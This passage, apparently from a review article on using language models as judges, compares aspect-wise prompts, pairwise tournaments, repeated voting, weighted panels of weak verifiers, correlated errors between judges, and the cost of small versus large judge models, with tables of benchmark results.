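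One of their examples shows why the instructions matter. Five judges checked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and three found the mistake. Of the two that missed it, one had to answer without going through the steps. The other had to check unit conversions. The problem had no units, so this judge found nothing wrong, and because the question was yes-or-no, that counted as a vote in favour of the solution.

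With 16 attempts per problem, the results varied with the generator. On programming problems attempted by Mistral-7B, a weak generator, the method succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 46% for taking the most common answer. On mathematics problems attempted by GPT-4o, it scored 76.3%, below both taking the most common answer (77.3%) and using a model trained to score answers (80.7%). Lifshitz and colleagues chose each subject's set of judges by testing different sets on separate problems, so the method needs some labelled data.

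*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) replaces the approvals with comparisons. Eight attempts enter a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges compare two attempts, each on its own aspect, and either choose the better one or state no preference. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two choices conflict, the system picks one of them at random. The attempt with more votes advances.

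In one match, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20, with rotations counted as different. The number 7 can only sit between 1 and 2, and once its position is fixed there are eight ways to place the rest. One attempt answered 8. The other multiplied by the seven possible positions and correctly answered 56. Each attempt looks sensible alone, but the missing factor of seven is easy to see when they are compared. Four of the five judges chose the correct attempt, and the judge for units abstained because it had nothing to check.

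The table gives success rates when GPT-5.2 generated the attempts and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, and the chess task is to complete a legal move. In the "general comparisons" column, the judges only chose which attempt was better, five times per match.

| Task | Most common answer | Approvals by aspect | General comparisons | Comparisons by aspect |
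|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT | 26.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess moves | 52.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

General side-by-side comparisons of attempts did worse than separate approvals by aspect on all four tasks, and also when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the generator. Combining the two methods, by comparing attempts on each aspect, worked best. General comparisons use as many calls per match as comparisons by aspect, so the advantage of separate aspects does not come only from asking more often. Kwok and colleagues' test of three criteria lacked this control. The result agrees with Naik and colleagues' finding that varied prompts beat repeated ones on proofs.

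The advantage of tournaments over approvals was statistically clear in seven of ten comparisons, which covered the two large generators on five tasks, including one on choosing strong chess moves. It wasn't clear for either generator on HMMT, which had only 93 problems. Tournaments also use more computation. Seven matches with five judges and two orders take 70 calls, against 40 for approvals, and each call includes two attempts instead of one. Guan and Du estimate up to four times as many input tokens. The rounds must also run one after another, so the user waits longer.

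Comparing two attempts helps a judge notice where they differ, but the judge's own knowledge still limits how well it can tell which is right. With 16 attempts per problem by GPT-5.2, at least one was correct on about 87% of the AIME problems, and the tournament picked a correct one for nearly all of those. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one was correct on 28% of the questions, and the tournament picked a correct one for only a little over half of those.

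As in Kwok and colleagues' study, small judges improved on the output of larger generators, but no larger judge was given the same attempts to choose from. The gap in ability between judge and generator was also modest. GPT-5-mini's most common answer was right on 53% of the AIME problems, compared with 66% for GPT-5.2.

### Why no wording wins everywhere

The methods that helped most give the judge something specific to compare the answer with, such as a reference answer, a criterion, the original question or a rival attempt. The judge then has to do less of the work of deciding what a correct answer would look like. The choice of comparison also determines which errors the judge can catch. For example, a reference answer won't expose the flaw in the polygon proof, but a second proof might, unless it contains the same mistake.

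Wording also changes how readily a judge says yes, and judges differ in how readily they say yes to begin with. RuVerBench added a short instruction to count a criterion as met only if the output satisfies it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 and GLM-5.1's by 4.6. With the default prompt, Kimi K2.6 leads Qwen3.5-27B by about 84% to 74% on the full benchmark. If their starting scores on the smaller test set were similar to these, the extra instruction put Qwen3.5-27B ahead by about 86% to 75%.

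Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges on coding records, yet its score moved almost as much as the weakest one's, although the researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The judges differed more clearly in the direction their scores moved. About 83% of the coding criteria are met, so a judge that tends to say yes will look reasonable most of the time but miss many of the failures. A strict instruction corrects that habit but makes an already careful judge too harsh, as Mahdavi and colleagues found with proofs. A lenient instruction to accept anything equivalent in meaning lowered the scores of five of the six judges.

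*SLMJury* found that the effect of a persona also depends on the model. When the prompt told the judge to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on quick verdicts fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed. A strict academic persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about one point on quick verdicts and by 12 points when the model reasoned first. The researchers think reasoning gave it more opportunity to doubt correct answers.

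For checklists too, Furuhashi and colleagues found no method that was best for every judge and task. Making GPT-4o's checklists as specific as possible worked well when GPT-4o was the judge on LLMBar, while a simpler published method suited Llama-3.1-8B better. A developer who changes the judge, or the kind of work it does, therefore has to test the prompt again on answers already marked right or wrong.

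## Why does asking again stop helping, and can extra judges do harm?

Instead of searching for the right prompt, a developer can ask the judge several times and count the votes. On paper this works extremely well. Suppose a judge accepts a correct proof 85% of the time and a flawed one 40% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. It now makes twelve calls, and a proof passes if at least eight of them approve. If the calls are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, the chance of passing is

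P = Σ_j C(12, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(12 − j), with j running from 8 to 12

Here q is the chance that a single call approves, and C(12, j) is the number of ways to pick j calls out of twelve. P is 98% when q = 0.85 and 6% when q = 0.40, so balanced accuracy rises to 96%.

Real gains are far smaller. When Naik and colleagues used this eight-of-twelve rule with their varied prompts, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. In *SLMJury*, voting added only 0.06%.

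The formula overstates how much voting helps because the 40% is an average over different proofs. At one extreme, every flawed proof has a 40% chance of passing each call, and voting stops nearly all of them. At the other extreme, 40% of the flawed proofs pass every call and the rest fail every call. All twelve calls then return the same verdict, and the vote still passes 40% of the flawed proofs. Real judges fall between these extremes. Asking once about each proof can't distinguish the two extremes, because both pass 40% of flawed proofs on a single call.

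### Random and systematic error

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of a judge's error repetition can remove. They consider pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. Let p be the probability that the judge misranks a pair by scoring the wrong solution at least as high as the correct one. Then

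p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, or systematic error, and it is zero only if the judge never misranks the pair. The second term is the variance of the outcome, or random error. It is zero if the judge always ranks the pair the same way, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a judge compares 100 such pairs. On 80 of them it prefers the wrong solution 20% of the time, and on the other 20 it does so 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if it judges each pair repeatedly and takes the majority verdict.

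| Calls per pair | Total error | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 26.2% | 9.3 | 16.9 |
| 9 | 21.2% | 1.9 | 19.3 |
| Unlimited | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0 |

Voting corrects the judge's mistakes on the 80 easy pairs but makes its verdicts on the other 20 worse. The error can't fall below 20%, the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the wrong solution more often than not.

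In the experiments, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote 128 solutions per problem and then judged their own solutions. The problems came from a mathematics competition, a programming benchmark and a set of puzzles. Buvanesh and colleagues ran each scoring procedure 20 times to estimate p for every pair.

Adding rounds of scoring kept reducing random error, but systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. The early fall comes from pairs that the judge gets right slightly more often than not. A pair that the judge gets wrong 40% of the time (p = 0.4) adds 0.16 to systematic error after one call but nothing after enough calls. With the best method, going from 10 rounds to 20 cut random error by 19% to 28% and changed systematic error by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the total, and its estimated share with unlimited rounds is 91% to 99%.

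That last range comes from extending a fitted curve well beyond the data. Ties also count as misrankings, so two solutions that always score 10 out of 10 look like a systematic error even though the judge prefers neither. But the plateau appears in the measured data, and it explains why a judge can become steadily more self-consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Scoring solutions in groups

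Asking the judge a different question can sometimes correct an error that repeating the same question can't. Buvanesh and colleagues propose a method called SCORPIO, which shuffles the solutions, divides them into groups of four and has the judge score the solutions in each group in one call. It then reshuffles and repeats, and each solution's final score is its average across rounds. With 128 solutions, a round takes 32 calls.

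One of the competition problems gives three equations for positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. The first equation is x^(log₂ yz) = 2⁸ × 3⁴, and the others have the same form. If X, Y and Z are the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z, the first equation fixes the value of X(Y + Z), and the others fix similar products. These products don't change if X, Y and Z all switch sign, so the solutions come in pairs. One solution gives xyz = 576 and the other gives 1/576, which is the correct answer. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 attempts, 45 were right and 67 gave 576, based on the assumption that x, y and z are greater than 1.

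When the model scored one of the wrong solutions by itself 20 times, it gave full marks 19 times. Averaging more calls would hardly have changed that score. When the model scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 out of 20 cases. One of these groups had three solutions answering 576 and one answering 1/576. The model compared the answers, found that the logarithms could be negative, and gave the three wrong solutions a 1 and the correct one a 10.

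The method works best when groups contain a correct solution. On this problem, a random group that includes a given wrong solution has about a 73% chance of also including a correct one. If only 5 of the 128 solutions had been correct, that chance would have been about 11%. So on the hardest problems, most groups would have no correct solution for the judge to compare with the wrong ones.

On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO picked a correct solution 2 to 7 points more often than the better of two rival methods, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On programming, all the methods performed about equally well. In a separate comparison on the mathematics problems, with GPT-OSS-20B judging on a single criterion, SCORPIO beat Kwok and colleagues' tournament by 8 points. Increasing the group size to eight raised systematic error on programming, perhaps because it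 is hard to compare eight programs at once.

Even so, SCORPIO levelled off well short of a perfect judge, which would succeed whenever at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. Averaged over the two models and three benchmarks, SCORPIO's success rate was 14.3 points lower. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro also levelled off, about 9 points below perfect selection, when choosing among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks.

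### When extra judges accept more wrong answers

Voting made the results on the 20 bad pairs in the table worse, and the same can happen when a judge accepts or rejects single answers. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Of the correct answers, 90% pass every call and 10% pass none. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible and pass 75% of calls, while the other 40% pass only 5%. A single call therefore accepts 90% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones. A majority vote over many calls still accepts 90% of the correct answers, but it also accepts every plausible wrong answer, which is 60% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% to 50%.

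The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let c be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that the vote accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

cT / (cT + (1 − c)F) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c) × (F/T))

The share of accepted answers that are correct falls exactly when F/T rises. So extra calls do harm if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances, but false acceptances can rise without doing harm. If each correct answer in the example passed 60% of calls instead, voting would raise T from 60% to 100%, and the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 46% to 53%.

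Iyengar tested the condition on real verdicts from eight LLM judges, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. The table shows the effect of replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Change in the system's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.7% to 53.4% (× 1.05) | 93.1% to 95.5% (× 1.03) | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
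| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote tends to accept them too. The harm is slight, though, and balanced accuracy stays at about 71%. On GPQA, fewer of the judges seem to accept the wrong answers, and voting clearly helps.

The larger drawback of extra calls is that they use money that could go to more attempts by the generator. Iyengar counts a judge call as costing the same as one attempt. A system that always made nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best use of its budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, even though the extra calls improved the verdicts there. A system that always made one call fell short by 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA.

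A stricter rule can prevent some of the false acceptances. Under a rule like Naik and colleagues', which requires two-thirds of the calls to approve, an answer passes with enough calls only if more than two-thirds of them approve it. The plausible wrong answers in the example would still pass, because 75% of calls approve them. Requiring 80% would stop them without rejecting any more correct answers, because each correct answer is approved by either every call or none. No threshold can stop a wrong answer that every call approves.

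The right threshold also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models, models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often than the 8B model's with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, about what chance would produce. So a strong generator may fool judges partly because all its answers score higher, which a developer can correct by using some labelled answers to set a threshold for each generator.

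Extra candidates can do harm too. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks among k candidates. If the judge's standard is close to the truth, more candidates always reduce the error. If it is far enough off, the error can grow once k passes an optimal value, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge rates highly. The paper also reports similar optimal values in tests with small language models on school mathematics.

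### Weighting many weak judges

If repetition fails because one judge keeps making the same mistakes, the natural response is to use several different judges. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single strong judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* describes such a panel as cheaper and less likely to favour its own models' answers.

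The most impressive results for this approach come from Weaver, the system described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). It combines 33 judges and reward models, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are much better than others, so a plain average wastes information. With plenty of labelled answers, a weighted combination can beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. Weaver estimates the weights with almost no labels, from how often the verifiers agree.

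A simplified case with three verifiers shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones. A verifier with accuracy a has an edge over guessing of e = 2a − 1. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, two of them agree on a share (1 + e₁e₂)/2 of the answers, so the product of their edges can be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first verifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third.

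These accuracies determine how much each vote should count. Suppose the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it. A majority vote would reject the answer, but it is probably correct. The first verifier's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is correct, and the two rejections divide those odds by 4 and by 1.5. That leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

Weaver first drops verifiers that accept too many or too few answers. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers, fitting all the pairs of verifiers at once. It uses labels for 1% of the data to estimate how many answers are correct and to set thresholds. The table shows its average success on four benchmarks when Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question.

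| How the system chooses an answer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| One highly ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7%, but it generated a single answer of its own rather than choosing from the same 100 answers. Weaver also helped when the generator and all the verifiers had at most about 8 billion parameters, raising the success rate to 70.0% from 57.2% for the most common answer. That is close to the 71.6% for the 70B generator's most common answer.

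Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation needed for verification by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the data from a benchmark and tested it on the rest, so it is specialized for one kind of question.

The main doubt about Weaver is whether verifiers make mistakes independently, as it assumes. Suppose the first verifier in the example is still right 90% of the time, but the other two are copies of each other and right only 60% of the time. The copies always agree, so the product of their edges appears to be 1. Each agrees with the first verifier on 58% of answers, which gives a product of 0.16. The same calculation then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good verifier's at 58%. Real verifiers aren't exact copies, and a pool of 33 should reduce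 the problem, but Weaver will still tend to overrate verifiers that share mistakes.

In a separate article, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen write that many weak verifiers seldom agree confidently on the same wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, the verifiers' collective decision was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly. This fits Iyengar's finding that extra judges help on GPQA, but not the results on MATH-500, where many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges.

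Iyengar also found that picking the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded on only about 43% of GPQA questions, less than the 46% to 49% with a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond. The question sets and the versions of Llama differ, but it isn't clear that this can explain a gap of nearly 30 points. Part of the gap could come from how the weights were fitted. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a variant that sorts questions by the share of correct attempts and fits separate weights for each level of difficulty. That sorting requires labels, so someone without them can't get any gain it brings.

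### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they pick which of two explanations fits a short story, and in RewardBench they pick the better of two chatbot answers. The last column shows an estimate of how accurate the vote would have been if the nine judges had made their mistakes independently.

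| Task | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Vote with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

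n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, against an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

Some of these shared mistakes may not be mistakes, because the correct label on the first three tasks is just the most common answer among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7. The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat.

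Neither different prompts nor more reasoning made the panel's judges more independent of one another. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the number of effective votes at about 2.2. Reasoning before answering lowered it to 1.9 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. A weighting method closely related to Weaver's, which also infers each judge's accuracy from agreement among the judges, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the plain vote.

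Other studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer when they are answering questions rather than judging answers. These shared mistakes matter for any judge that checks an answer by solving the problem itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Weak judges may therefore make more varied mistakes than strong ones, but they also make more of them.

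More recent tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

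*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on small judges. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true statements from a fact-checking dataset. A panel of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B then accepted or rejected the altered statements from memory. All three accepted the same wrong number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same wrong name 18.1 times as often. The second multiple is probably larger because each judge accepted fewer wrong names, which makes the rate expected by chance tiny. The correlations were similar, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. When the judges had a trusted reference, they never all accepted the same false statement.

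Correlations between pairs of judges don't fully show how often all the judges will be wrong at once. Three judges can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and still differ in how often all three fail together. They could all be wrong on 25% of items, with exactly one wrong on each of the others. Or they could never all be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on 75% of items and none wrong on the rest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can succeed when every member is wrong, so the rate at which all fail together limits any panel's accuracy. Among 67 models answering MATH-500 questions, that rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times what the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 questions, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

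### A more different judge or a more accurate one?

Developers who can choose a second judge often pick one from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how little this may achieve. If two judges each accept a share f of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

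The table gives three illustrative cases.

| False claims each judge accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The correlation drops from the first row to the second by as much as Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. That drop removes less than 2 points, while halving each judge's own error rate removes more than 5.

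Their measurements, from 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, show even less benefit from mixing model families. With one kind of probe that reads a model's activations, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes made fewer shared errors than the models' written verdicts, 9.1% against 13.3%, but only because they were more accurate, and the errors they did make overlapped at least as much as those in the verdicts.

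Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Each judge assesses two opposite statements in separate calls, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two judges both accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept only the false statement, so it gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78%, depending on the dataset, of the false claims that both models' written verdicts accepted.

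Buvanesh and colleagues found that a better judge can remove systematic error that remains after repeated judging. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own solutions, the error on pairs fell from 17% to 7% in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in programming. The share of problems on which the judge picked a correct solution rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than Qwen3.5-4B and comes from another company, but Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the original judge's family, also did better than the original judge.

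Using different judges helps more when they are about equally good. Chen found that at matched quality, a mixture of models with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. In Buvanesh and colleagues' programming test, Gemma-4-E4B had about as much systematic error as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of all pairs, and Qwen alone on 6.2%. Settling every disagreement correctly would remove about a third of Qwen's errors, because both models prefer the wrong program in the other two-thirds.

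## Does the smaller model still win when the larger one gets the same procedure or budget?

Naik and colleagues didn't run their full set of prompts on the frontier models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave cheap and expensive judges the same procedures, but on a different task.

### Five judges, nine strategies

Of Soumik's five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o counted as frontier models in mid-2025. The other two were the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3-70B. Each judge received a question with two answers and replied A, B or tie. The nine strategies were a plain prompt, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the order of the answers, repeated calls to one model, a vote among models from different companies, a reference answer, and two combinations of these.

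The cheaper combination calls the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Each time, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, reasons step by step, and gives a verdict. The verdict stands if both calls agree, and otherwise the result is a tie.

The table shows how often each judge matched the label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar.

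| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

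On MT-Bench, Flash with the combined strategy beats Claude with the plain prompt by 13 points. When Claude uses the same strategy, Flash's lead shrinks to 1.5 points.

The remaining 1.5 points are 6 pairs out of 400, too few to distinguish from noise. Soumik compares strategies with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one side gets right and the other gets wrong. By that test, a lead of 6 would be significant only if Claude was never right where Flash was wrong. That is very unlikely, since even Flash with the plain prompt was right on 17 pairs that Flash with the combined strategy got wrong.

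A tie is still a good result for Flash, which cost about $0.001 per comparison against $0.015 for Claude. Flash also beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.5 points with the same strategy. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect differences of 4 to 5 points, so this lead may be real. However, 71.0% is the highest of 25 scores in the main comparison, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated a little by luck.

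Part of Flash's gain probably comes from calling more ties. People had called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, but Flash called only 17 with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined strategy. LLMBar has no ties, so every tie a judge calls there is a mistake, and swapping the order of the answers without the other changes lowered all five judges' scores. Claude did best on LLMBar with a single call and step-by-step reasoning, scoring 4 points higher than Flash with the same prompt. That gap is 8 pairs out of 200, so it may also be chance. Which of the two models scores higher depends on the strategy and the benchmark.

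Soumik also built 375 pairs to measure biases. In some of them, both answers have the same content, but one uses markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) and the other is plain prose. In a sample of 30 such pairs, Flash chose the formatted answer 90% of the time, Claude 83% and two human readers 57%. The combined strategy didn't fix this, and Claude's preference for formatting became slightly stronger. Flash and Claude are about equally biased here, so using the larger model doesn't avoid the problem.

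### Twelve small calls or one large call

Soumik's prices date from 2025. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges cost in September 2026 on 120 ordinary judgments, including billed reasoning tokens. The twelve-call column below, which is not in the paper, multiplies the fee for one call by twelve, the number of calls in the proof ensemble. Some fees are ranges because providers didn't report all usage.

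| Judge | 1,000 judgments, one call each | Twelve calls each | JudgeBench accuracy, one call | Median delay, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.23–0.43 | $2.70–5.20 | 71.1% | 0.55 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | $6.10 | 76.0% | 0.87 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $3.02–5.02 | $36–60 | 74.3% | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | | 87.4% | 3.14 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | | 93.1% | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | | 93.1% | 1.89 s |

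Twelve calls to Gemini 3 Flash cost the same as one call to GPT-5.6 Sol. On JudgeBench, those twelve calls would have to raise Flash's accuracy by 17 points to match Sol's. The proof ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by about 10 points on a different task.

Twelve calls to Qwen3.8-27B cost roughly three to five times as much as one call to GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-27B costs less than a tenth as much per token, but it writes much more before answering, so each of its judgments costs at least a quarter as much as one from GPT-6 Astra.

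These judges mostly ran at low reasoning effort and gave no explanation, so input made up much of their cost. Checking a proof takes far more writing, so the price of output matters most. Per million output tokens, GPT-OSS-120B costs $0.60, Gemini 3 Flash $3, Gemini 3.1 Pro $12 and GPT-6 Astra $50. If every call writes the same number of tokens, twelve calls to GPT-OSS-120B cost 60% as much as one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while twelve calls to Gemini 3 Flash cost three times as much. The twelve GPT-OSS-120B calls stop being cheaper once each writes about 1.7 times as many tokens as the Gemini 3.1 Pro call.

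Running the twelve calls in parallel avoids most of the extra delay, but the system may have to wait for the slowest call. If 5% of calls are slow, the chance that at least one of twelve is slow is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The slowest 5% of Qwen3.6-27B's calls took over 23 seconds, partly because of rate limits, so nearly half of its verdicts could take that long.

### Spending the budget on more attempts

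When the judge is choosing among attempts, computing time saved on judging can be used to generate more attempts. In the 2025 paper *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing time between generating solutions and judging them. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated solutions to competition mathematics problems. One verifier, with 7 billion parameters, reads each solution once and returns a score without writing anything. The other verifier writes out its reasoning twice for each solution.

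On one graphics processor, generating eight solutions took 397 seconds on average. Scoring them took 4 seconds with the score-only verifier and 1,060 seconds with the reasoning verifier. In 20 minutes, a system can generate and judge 32 solutions with the score-only verifier, compared with more than four but fewer than eight with the reasoning verifier.

Used by itself, the score-only verifier was not good enough. On the 2025 AIME competition, picking the highest-scoring of 32 solutions succeeded 62.7% of the time, less than the 66.6% for the most common answer. Montgomery and colleagues therefore group the solutions by final answer, average the scores in each group, and subtract a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

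average score − √(ln N / (n + 1))

N is the number of solutions, and n is the number that reach the answer being scored. Suppose 15 of 32 solutions reach one answer, with an average score of 1.0, and a single solution reaches another, with a score of 1.8. The penalties are 0.47 and 1.32. Subtracting them leaves 0.53 for the common answer and 0.48 for the other, so the common answer wins. This rule raised the success rate to 70.2%.

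With less than about 20 minutes per problem, the weak verifier beat the reasoning verifier by up to 10%. With much larger budgets, extra solutions stopped helping and the reasoning verifier did better. So a weak verifier can be the better choice even if it is the worse judge, provided the generator often finds the right answer and the budget is small. The experiment doesn't show that the weak verifier could safely accept or reject a single solution, because the method relies on comparing many solutions.

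### Judges that write nothing

Other developers have since built general-purpose judges that give a verdict without writing anything out first. In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, which takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Kev-4B and the other quick-verdict models in Subramanian's tests work the same way. Jev is cheap, but it may not be small, because TypeSafe hasn't published its size. The open models that match its accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests have 27 to 31 billion parameters.

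Li and colleagues compared Jev with sixteen other judges. Fourteen of them had the same instructions as Jev and, like Jev, gave only a verdict and probabilities. The table compares Jev with GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: pick the better answer | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| HaluEval: decide whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Compare a final answer with a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
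| JudgeBench: pick the correct answer to a hard question | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| RM-Bench: pick the better answer when the worse one is more elaborate | 76.6% | 90.1% |

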